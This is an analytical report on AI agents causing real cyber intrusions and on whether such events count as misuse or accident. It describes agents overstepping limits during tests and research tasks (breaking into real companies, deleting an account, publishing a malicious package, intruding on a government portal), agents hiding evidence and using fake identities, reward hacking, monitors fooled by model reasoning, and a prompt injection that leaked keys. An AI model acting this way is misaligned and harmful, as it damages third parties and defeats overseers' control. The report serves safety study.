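One target was an AI vendor that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software from other systems. The attacker placed malicious instructions in material that the vendor's system processed. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models have difficulty telling the text they should analyse from the instructions they should follow. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI companies' models.

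In the two 2025 cases, GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 directed their own agents against other people's computers. Here, by contrast, an AI system that the vendor had set up for a legitimate purpose took a harmful step against the vendor itself. The attacker then used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets, at the vendor's expense.

The actor also tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Some of its tools tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them without human supervision. The actor's stated goal was to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways, all of which failed. Anthropic emphasises that the stolen keys came from its customers and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems.

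### Human control and the severity of attacks

The first of Anthropic's two caveats about these cases is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They did much of the work of choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money from what they had stolen. Even when agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, a human had usually decided whom to attack and why. GTG-1002's operators kept control of much the same things, so in this respect the espionage campaign was an early example of what became common.

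The other caveat is that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more severe. Several of the most serious compromises in the September report came from operations in which a human directed every step. GTG-10007 had 13 agents that collected documents on a fixed schedule without human involvement, but much of what they gathered was already public, such as American military publications and contract notices. This highly autonomous system did far less direct damage than GTG-20006, whose operators chose each target.

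Autonomy can still increase total harm by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a break-in earns a criminal $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 of skilled labour. Nobody would attempt it for the money. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, the same break-in makes a profit of $1,800. Anthropic expects lower costs to make previously marginal targets worthwhile and to encourage attackers to go after more of them with less attention to each. The church that GTG-2002 extorted may have been an early example.

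## Intrusions by AI models without a malicious user

In 2026, AI models also broke into real systems when nobody wanted them to. They took credentials, copied files and in one case deleted a user's account, so to the victims these intrusions looked much like criminal ones. But the people running the models were testing them or asking them to do research.

The first of these cases to become public was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, models that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. When OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents.

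### Anthropic's review of its tests

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that in six of them the model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers that screen customers' requests,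 because Anthropic wanted to measure everything they could do.

The break-ins were simple and relied on things like weak passwords. Even so, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but the chance that a Claude model with an open connection will attack a third party could be far higher. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs actually had an open connection, or in how many the model got stuck and had a reason to look elsewhere. Four of the six runs were also repeats of a single exercise, so they are closer to one accident than to four.

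The rate also depends on which records Anthropic searched and how thoroughly. The July review missed a set of transcripts, and a seventh run turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. This rate is lower mostly because the search covered many more transcripts, not because the models had become safer. Neither rate applies to customers' use of Claude, since customers rarely order an attack and their requests go through the classifiers.

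### What each model believed

Investigators infer what a model believed from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions. That text can be incomplete or misleading, so Anthropic (2026) also ran experiments for a longer assessment published in September. Researchers replayed a transcript from a chosen point, sometimes after changing the evidence in it, and recorded what the model did next. They also paused replays to ask the model questions.

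#### Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs of the same exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across the website of a real company with almost the same name as the fictional company. It downloaded user records, read private chats and deleted an account.

The model recognised that the company was real and carried on. When researchers paused the replays and questioned it, its answers identified the company as real in 89% of cases, but in 75% of cases they also claimed authorisation. It seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When researchers asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

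The replays support this reading. Evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, but evidence that the model lacked permission changed it a lot.

| Change to the replay | Share in which the model acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
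| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

So the model made a careless mistake about authorisation. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

#### Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 read a document in its exercise that named a piece of software the fictional company's staff would install. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get Python software. This took about 1,400 actions, many of them attempts to register an account. At one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number.

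The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. All of them probably belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. According to Anthropic, it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged, although the date was correct. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for part of the exercise.

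#### The model that stopped

The remaining run in the July disclosure involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested whether the connection was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into some machines neighbouring its original target on the network, which it assumed had been set up for other contestants.

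More than 400 actions after those break-ins began, the model came across a company's name, recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped without being told to. In July, Anthropic said this made it cautiously optimistic, because the newest of the three models had behaved best.

The replays weakened that conclusion. When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about even odds of stopping within 120 actions (0.945¹² ≈ 0.51). But if the reasoning that led it to continue after one warning also led it to continue after the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

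Two changes made the model much more reliable. It stopped in every replay in which researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken exercise without a penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target.

#### The fourth incident

The seventh run, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that it could no longer complete the exercise and tried to end it, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried to end the exercise seven more times.

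In between, it explored and found a machine belonging to an outside party. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it never described the environment as simulated. It mostly treated the machines as part of the exercise, and considered in only 1% of its reasoning passages that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise. Given how the research model behaved when it had a way out, a working exit command might well have prevented this intrusion.

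### How much the false belief explains

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs the test.) On this account, the models had acted reasonably on false information the company had given them.

Anthropic changed its view on 31 August, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two failures in the models themselves. The September assessment examined both in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

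Mythos 5 is the clearest example of biased reasoning. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs that the original had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the original clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is weaker evidence of bias than these figures suggest, because the copies saw each output without the earlier context. The original had read that it was in a simulation, which would affect how it interpreted the outputs.

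The replays are stronger evidence because they show what happened when the model's stated belief changed. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the malicious package. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If the false belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have made the model go ahead less often.

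The belief still had some effect. When researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Being unsure whether the system was live had not stopped the model, whereas a responsible human tester would stop and ask.

The model's own earlier actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the stated scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

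A model's written reasoning about its situation can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. But outsiders have more information here than in the GTG-1002 case, because the company published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation.

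### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident at the end of July. Its agents had internet access by design, not because of a misconnected network. The institute wanted them to be able to download tools, and it wanted the test to show what a capable attacker might do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

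This rate is much higher than Anthropic's 1 in 23,500, but the two measure different things. Every AISI run had internet access, and the institute counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. The difference does show that Anthropic's figure is a poor guide to the rate for a model with an open internet connection and a hard task.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left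 behind.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents in its own four incidents, but its assessment did not cover AISI's tests. Confusion is a less convincing explanation when a model hides evidence, although the model could still have thought the people it was deceiving were characters in an exercise. AISI describes the evidence about what its agents believed as mixed.

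The difficulty of the task explains part of the behaviour. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led the agent to think it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. Three of the four models in Anthropic's incidents had failed to find the flag or lost their target before they targeted outsiders. But some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

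In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison fits, since a genie grants the wish and ignores everything the wisher took for granted. The institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving strangers, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

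### The Medicare statistics portal

All the tests at Anthropic and AISI involved an instruction to hack something. However, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system after OpenAI's research team had asked it to research public spending on medicine.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early in the morning of 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

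The agent got the portal's server to run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Coker adds that the portal holds non-sensitive information and that the agent tried several techniques before it got in.

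The direct harm was therefore small, but the agent had moved from looking for information to testing its access to someone else's computer. Reading a file might conceivably help to answer a question about medical spending, but writing the test file served only to check how much control the agent had over the server, as an intruder would.

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That may be true of Claude, whose public versions have extra safeguards. But the Medicare case shows that an agent from another leading company could turn an ordinary research question into an intrusion without such safeguards.

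OpenAI has reported other cases. In September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing them, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The following month the company disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It classed two as critical, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, but the published cases are too few to show how often its agents do this.

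### Separating the causes

These intrusions were all accidents, but their causes differed. A model may act on false information from its environment, keep working on a legitimate task after it should have stopped, or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. An intrusion can have more than one of these causes.

| Case | False belief | Over-persistence | Unwanted aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | That the company had agreed to take part | Yes | None found |
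| Mythos 5 | That the internet was simulated | Yes, even when in doubt | None found |
| Research model | That the internet was a replica | Yes, until it stopped | None found |
| Early Opus 4.6 | That the machines belonged to the exercise | Partly, since it could not quit | None found |
| AISI's agents | Unclear | Yes | None reported |
| Medicare agent | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Hugging Face breach | None reported | Possibly | Cheating on the test |

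A model can cause an accident by acting on a false belief, even if nothing is wrong with its aims. The early Opus 4.6 run is perhaps the closest to this, since the model had repeatedly tried to stop. But Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that what they had been told was wrong, so the false statement in Anthropic's prompts cannot fully explain what they did.

Over-persistence is the most common of the three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the same behavior in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, where a model continues toward its goal after its own reasoning has identified a problem. This description fits Mythos 5 well but fits the early Opus 4.6 less well, because that model's reasoning hardly mentioned the problem.

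The same tendency appears outside cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming jobs that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. In a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and because the models correctly described at least part of the situation as fake whenever they did serious harm.

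There is much less evidence of models pursuing an unwanted aim. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal beyond the assigned exercise. The Hugging Face breach comes closest, because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, but they went after the test answers instead. Even there, the models may have been pursuing the assigned aim of completing the test, but by means OpenAI didn't want. Or they may have learned to pursue a high score for its own sake, whether or not they earned it.

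An experiment at Anthropic makes the second description more plausible. Researchers trained a Claude model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating, a practice known as reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested did. Anthropic reports that in other simulations the same model tampered with the system that scored it and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

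This shows that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to attack outsiders for a better score. It does not establish that OpenAI's models were trained this way. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its own training contributed to the July incidents, though it could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause. If Anthropic is right, over-persistence and the pursuit of an unwanted aim may both come from training that rewarded models for finishing a task without checking how they did it.

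## Whether misuse and accident stay distinct

When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a test, it did much the same thing as the copies of Claude that GTG-1002 directed. In both cases the model had been given false information about its situation, entered systems without their owners' permission, and took data. The spies lied to the model deliberately, while Anthropic misinformed it by mistake. Most people would call the espionage misuse and the test an accident. Whether the two still differ in kind, when a model takes the harmful steps in both, depends on what "misuse" and "accident" refer to.

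### Three views

The intent view is that misuse and accident stay distinct because the category of a harm depends on what the people involved wanted. Its other premise is that humans chose GTG-1002's targets and the kind of victim GTG-2002 went after, whereas nobody at Anthropic wanted a break-in at a real company. If both premises are true, the number of steps the model took makes no difference, just as a burglary is still a burglary if the burglar sends a trained dog through the window. The AI Incident Database treats the human as the one who acts in the espionage case, which it lists under a title in which a Chinese state-linked operator "Reportedly Uses Claude Code".

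On the developer view, misuse and accident merge, because an accident happens when a system does harm by behaving in a way its developer did not want. Anthropic trains Claude not to break into systems without authorisation, but Claude broke into them for the extortionist, for the spies and in the tests. On this view, the same kind of failure occurred each time, and in the first two cases the criminals only triggered it.

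According to the causes view, a single intrusion can be both misuse and accident, because harmful events usually have several causes. "Misuse" refers to a cause in someone's purposes, and "accident" refers to a cause in the system or the way people set it up.

If an accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended, then GTG-2002's extortion as a whole was not an accident, because the user intended it. On the causes view, "accident" therefore has to refer to a failure that contributed to the intended harm, such as a model missing obvious signs of a crime, rather than to the harm itself.

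### Whose intention the definitions refer to

Each view can find support in a published definition, because the definitions refer to different people's intentions.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case where a human designer had an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Its main example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The definition doesn't mention the user, which hardly matters for a cleaning robot because the designer and the user both want a clean office and an intact vase. But when a criminal uses a coding agent for a break-in, the designer and the user want opposite things, and a definition based only on the designer's objective makes the break-in look like a failure of the system.

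Although this seems to favour the developer view, Amodei and colleagues did not mean to include criminals. Near the end of the paper, they list related problems that they treat separately from accidents, including "abuse", the use of machine learning to harm people, and "security", which covers attacks on machine-learning systems. The word "unexpected" is also a problem. Anthropic didn't want the espionage, but it could hardly have been surprised that someone tried, because by the time it detected GTG-1002 in September 2025, it had already described GTG-2002 and predicted more operations of that sort.

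*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real-world cases to find what such frameworks neglect. The original paper sorts accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong, and a person who lies to a finished system is outside that process.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) refers instead to the user, warning that malfunctions can create serious risks "even when users have no intention to cause harm". This fits the intent view because it separates malfunctions from malicious use by what the user wanted. Read literally, though, "even when" allows that a system could also malfunction while a criminal is using it.

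Bengio and colleagues keep the same main categories in the 2026 edition. They put cyberattacks as a whole under malicious use, which fits the Medicare break-in less well because it had no malicious user.

#### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most precise definitions. It distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last of which play little part in these cases. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system does not know that its output will cause harm, and the user did not ask for or intend that harm.

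Much depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. A model counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm lies in the model or its training, even if the model can't put that reason into words. They call this an intrinsic reason, as opposed to an extrinsic one, which lies in the model's surroundings. For example, if an AI system tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the harm counts as a mistake.

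Shah and colleagues also give the example of an AI system that trades stocks. If training rewarded it for making money and punished it only when it was caught trading on inside information, it might come to honestly believe that its trades were legitimate. They still call this misalignment, because the false belief came from the training.

In the GTG-1002 case, Claude's false belief came from the operators, who told it that it was doing defensive testing. Opus 4.7's similar false belief came from the model itself. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation, but nobody had told it that the real company it found had agreed to take part. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, "misalignment" therefore describes Opus 4.7's conduct better than "mistake" does.

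The definitions can also overlap. Shah and colleagues don't count harm as a mistake if the user intended it, but they put no such condition on misalignment. If a model knows that its operator is committing a crime and helps anyway, against its developer's intent, the event meets the definitions of both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example of a mixture is a misaligned model that gets a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), whereas in GTG-2002's case the malicious person recruited the model.

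Shah and colleagues' summary of misalignment counts against this reading. They describe its main driver as the AI being an adversary, but a model that writes a ransom note when its operator asks is hardly that operator's adversary and is at most disobeying its developer.

#### Separate axes for actor and intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) separates the questions more fully. The MIT-led team has collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and recorded whether a human or an AI system causes each one, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

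Misuse is typically human and intentional, and an accident is typically AI and unintentional. The two axes also allow the other combinations. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that left a test connected to the internet was human and unintentional. Mythos 5's decision to publish a malicious package was arguably AI and intentional. Slattery and colleagues define an outcome as intentional if it is expected from pursuing a goal, and the model expected someone to install the package, although it thought the victims were simulated.

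Each risk can have only one value on each axis. An intrusion that results from a person and a model acting together therefore goes under "Other", along with risks whose cause is unclear. About 21% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues classified by cause are in that group. They acknowledge that their scheme simplifies matters, and that existing frameworks rarely explain how human decisions and AI behaviour interact. They also haven't tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

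### Six cases compared

The table covers the same four questions for each case. The hijacked agent is the AI vendor's evaluation system that GTG-50020 tricked into disclosing its credentials.

| Case | Who wanted the harm? | Who chose the step? | What did the model take itself to be doing? | Did it behave as its developer intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | The operator | The operator chose the crime and the methods, the model most commands | Security testing at first, but the extortion was visible by the end | No, it should have refused |
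| GTG-1002 | The operators | The operators chose targets and approved large steps, the model chose the rest | Defensive testing, according to Anthropic | No, though much of the work would have been acceptable with real permission |
| GTG-1002's invented credentials | Nobody | The model | Reporting its findings, presumably | No, its reports should have been true |
| Opus 4.7's test | Nobody | The model | An exercise that the company had agreed to join | No, it should have checked |
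| Medicare portal | Nobody | The model | Research on public spending | No, it should have kept to data it was allowed to see |
| Hijacked agent | An outside attacker | The attacker, through planted instructions | Its normal evaluation work, presumably | No, it should have ignored the instructions |

The last column contains "no" for all six cases. The developer view is therefore right that the model did something unwanted in every case, but that shared feature can't distinguish misuse from accident.

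The intent view separates misuse from accident better, because somebody wanted the harm in three of the cases and nobody did in the others. But GTG-1002's campaign includes both. Its operators wanted to steal secrets but did not want false passwords, which harmed only the operators. Anyone using the intent view has to classify each harm separately, because calling the whole campaign misuse would hide an unintended failure.

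The invented credentials are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues would count the model as knowing that a password was invented if researchers could detect this from its internal activity, even if the model could not say so. In that case, the invention would be closer to misalignment than to a mistake. Nobody has published such an analysis of the campaign, so outsiders don't have the evidence to choose between the two terms.

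The hijacked agent is the clearest case of both misuse and accident. The vendor was the system's user and wanted an evaluation. Neither the vendor nor the model's developer intended the disclosure, so it was an accident by the ordinary definition. It was also misuse, because the attacker deliberately used an AI system to cause it. Published taxonomies classify such a case differently. Amodei and colleagues would put it under security, and Slattery and colleagues have a separate subdomain for attacks on AI systems. Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the user wants, which is hard to apply when the attacker is not the user, though they compare their definition to an older one that includes compromising somebody else's system.

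The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which does not represent the OECD's official views, attributes the intrusions in Anthropic's tests to a "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments. This explanation covers the human error but omits Opus 4.7's assumption, during its test, that a real company had agreed to be attacked.

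The column on what the model thought it was doing is the least certain. Anthropic has published little of Claude's reasoning from the two criminal cases, and it later admitted it had been too confident about what Claude believed during its tests. The entry for GTG-1002 is based on Anthropic's statement that the operators convinced the model, and on the kind of requests they made.

### The honest tester

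To help locate the fault in each case, we can ask whether the model would have behaved the same way if exactly the same inputs had come from an honest security tester with the owner's permission instead of a criminal.

In one sense the answer is always yes. A model learns about its operator only through what reaches it, such as instructions, files and the output of its tools. If *x* stands for all of those inputs and *a* for an action, the probability of the action is the same whoever the operator is:

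P(*a* | *x*, criminal) = P(*a* | *x*, honest tester) = P(*a* | *x*)

It therefore helps to ask whether an honest tester would plausibly have sent those inputs. If so, the model had no way to tell the attacker from a tester, and the fault lies in its false belief that the work was authorised. Otherwise, the inputs revealed the crime and the model continued anyway.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an operator is a criminal after a request equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times likelier a criminal is than an honest tester to make that request. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 people who claim to be testers is a criminal, which gives odds of 1 to 99. If criminals and testers ask for network scans equally often, a request for a scan leaves the chance that the operator is a criminal at 1%. If criminals are 50 times likelier to ask for files ranked by their value to an intelligence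 service, that request raises the chance from 1% to about 34%. If they are 5,000 times likelier to ask for a ransom note addressed to a real organisation, that request raises it from 1% to about 98%.

#### The spies and the extortionist

Most of GTG-1002's requests resembled the network scan, since Anthropic says each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Dividing the work helped the spies more than a cover story alone could have. Suppose a criminal is three times as likely as a tester to make each of four otherwise independent requests. Together, the four requests multiply the odds of a crime by 81, which raises its probability from 1% to 45%. For a copy of the model that receives just one request, the probability rises to about 3%.

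An honest tester could have asked for most of what Claude did in GTG-1002, including the scans, the exploits and some copied data as proof, and would have wanted Claude to comply. The fault lies mostly in a false belief about authorisation, as it did in Anthropic's tests. The main exception is the ranking of stolen data by intelligence value, which the cover story did not explain.

Misuse and accident do not stay distinct in the GTG-2002 case. An honest security tester might have sent the early requests, but not the later ones for an extortion scheme. A firm that trains staff to handle ransomware might want a mock ransom note, but Anthropic does not report that the operator presented the extortion as an exercise. By the time the operator asked for help with extortion, the model had the information it needed to refuse.

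The operators' deception explains most of what GTG-1002's agents did, although these agents worked more independently than GTG-2002's. A human guided GTG-2002's agent throughout, yet deception does not explain its conduct in the last phase.

#### The cases without a criminal

Opus 4.7's operators were honest, but a criminal could copy Anthropic's test instructions word for word, tell an agent that it was in a simulation, and let it find a real company. Without the classifiers that screen customers' requests, the model would be just as likely to break in, and everyone would call the break-in misuse. Attackers already use similar pretexts. One, for example, told Gemini that the request was for a hacking competition.

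The same transcript could therefore record either an accident or a crime, depending only on the operator's purpose. This is the best evidence that the intent view describes how people use the words. It also means that little can be inferred from the label about how well the model behaved. In a related point about its tests, Anthropic wrote that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on how the model understands its situation, and the same is true of GTG-1002.

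The Medicare agent's operators, by contrast, were honest and, as far as anyone has reported, told it nothing false. They asked an innocent question and the agent carried out an intrusion, so the fault lies in the agent and in the safeguards it lacked. The invented credentials that GTG-1002 received also had nothing to do with authorisation, because an honest tester would probably have received invented credentials too.

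The hijacked agent is closer to GTG-2002, since no legitimate document would contain instructions for an evaluation system to disclose its keys. But it probably failed for a different reason, because it may not have detected that a stranger had started giving it instructions.

#### What the test leaves open

A model can pass this test and still have behaved badly. A careful human contractor asks for a signed agreement before attacking a bank's network, but Claude accepted the operators' word. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run, the model rarely questioned whether it had permission. If the 2025 models were also unlikely to question this, GTG-1002 did not need a very convincing story.

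Anthropic could investigate this by replaying some of GTG-1002's sessions without the cover story, or with a notice that the owner had not agreed to a test. It has done something similar with Opus 4.7, but has not published a replay of GTG-1002's sessions. If Claude went ahead just as often without the story, the false belief would explain much less than it seems to.

### Is every successful misuse an accident?

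Anthropic trains Claude to refuse break-ins, so whenever a criminal succeeds in using it for one, Claude does something its developer didn't want. If that is enough for an accident, the developer view has the awkward consequence that every successful misuse of Claude is an accident. The only cases of pure misuse would be failed attempts and crimes committed with models whose developers had no objection.

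The category would also depend on the standards a developer sets for its models. Suppose two criminals steal the same files using models from different developers, and the models behave identically. One developer tried to train its model to refuse and failed, while the other never tried. On the developer view, only the more careful developer has had an accident, so a company could reduce its number of accidents by lowering its standards.

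Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that goes against the developer's intent. Conflict with that intent is therefore part of what makes an event misuse, so the argument can't use it as evidence that the event is something else. Similarly, a burglary isn't an accident just because the burglar picked a lock that its maker intended to keep him out.

A defender of the developer view could reply that a lock only an expert can pick is a good lock, while one that opens for anybody who says "I live here" is defective. Similarly, a model's failure could count as an accident only when the model had enough information to refuse and went ahead anyway. The honest-tester test is meant to detect such cases. GTG-2002's ransom notes would count, and most of GTG-1002's scans would not.

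This is a much better version of the view, but it no longer merges misuse and accident. It treats some cases of misuse as also involving a failure by the model, which is the causes view.

Merging misuse and accident would also hide the fact that reducing one may conflict with reducing the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence could cause a catastrophe if misaligned, but that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of people causing one on purpose. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse. If misuse were merely a form of misalignment, better alignment should reduce both.

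Whether the conflict arises depends partly on whose wishes the model follows. A model would be more useful to someone like GTG-2002 if it reliably did what its operator asked, and less useful if it reliably kept to its developer's prohibitions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that, in principle, some approaches to alignment would not increase the risk of misuse.

### Acting through an unwitting agent

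The law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. Suppose a poisoner labels poison as medicine and pays an unsuspecting courier to deliver it, and the recipient dies. Criminal law treats the poisoner as the killer, even though the courier performed the last act and may have chosen the route. Lawyers in the common-law tradition call the courier an innocent agent.

GTG-1002's use of Claude fits the analogy of an unwitting courier fairly well, and the analogy supports the intent view. The more completely the operators deceived the model, the more clearly the intrusions were their own acts. GTG-2002 fits less well, because someone who writes ransom notes is not unwitting. A human assistant who wrote them would normally be guilty alongside the person giving the orders. No court can convict Claude, so the operator is the only criminal, but the model's part still needs an explanation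 other than innocence.

The analogy also assumes that the agent carries out something like the sender's plan, but an AI agent may choose most of the plan itself. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, examine this problem in the law of armed conflict. Civilians lose their normal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. To count as direct participation, an act must, among other conditions, directly cause the harm. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, the act must either bring about the harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does.

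Under this guidance, delay and distance do not affect whether a person directly causes harm. A person who plants a mine directly causes the explosion, even if it happens weeks later and chance decides who steps on it. Assembling parts for a bomb that others plant does not count as directly causing the explosion, even if the attack would have been impossible without the parts. Saito and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in where the decisions that produce the harm are made. The person who plants a mine has already built those decisions into the device.

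Saito and colleagues apply the test to civilian hackers. A hacker directly causes the harm by running an attack program that they had a language model draft, or by approving each step that an agent proposes. But if a hacker only gives a group of agents a goal, the agents make the decisions that produce the harm after the human has stopped taking part, so there is more than one causal step. The rule about coordinated operations doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the other participants are people. The law would treat this hacker like somebody who designs weapons, which Saito and colleagues think defeats the law's purpose.

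This is only an analogy for the 2025 cases, which were not part of an armed conflict. The rule also determines whom an army may attack, so a person it doesn't cover could still be guilty of a crime. But it shows that the link between a human's act and the harm can weaken as the agent makes more of the decisions, even when the human's intention stays the same.

Saito and colleagues propose describing that link by how much of the decision-making the human fixes when launching the system, which they call goal-specification granularity. GTG-1002's operators fixed the target and approved the main steps. When they authorised a break-in, they were like the hacker who approves an agent's proposals, but while Claude moved through a network by itself, they were closer to the hacker who had left.

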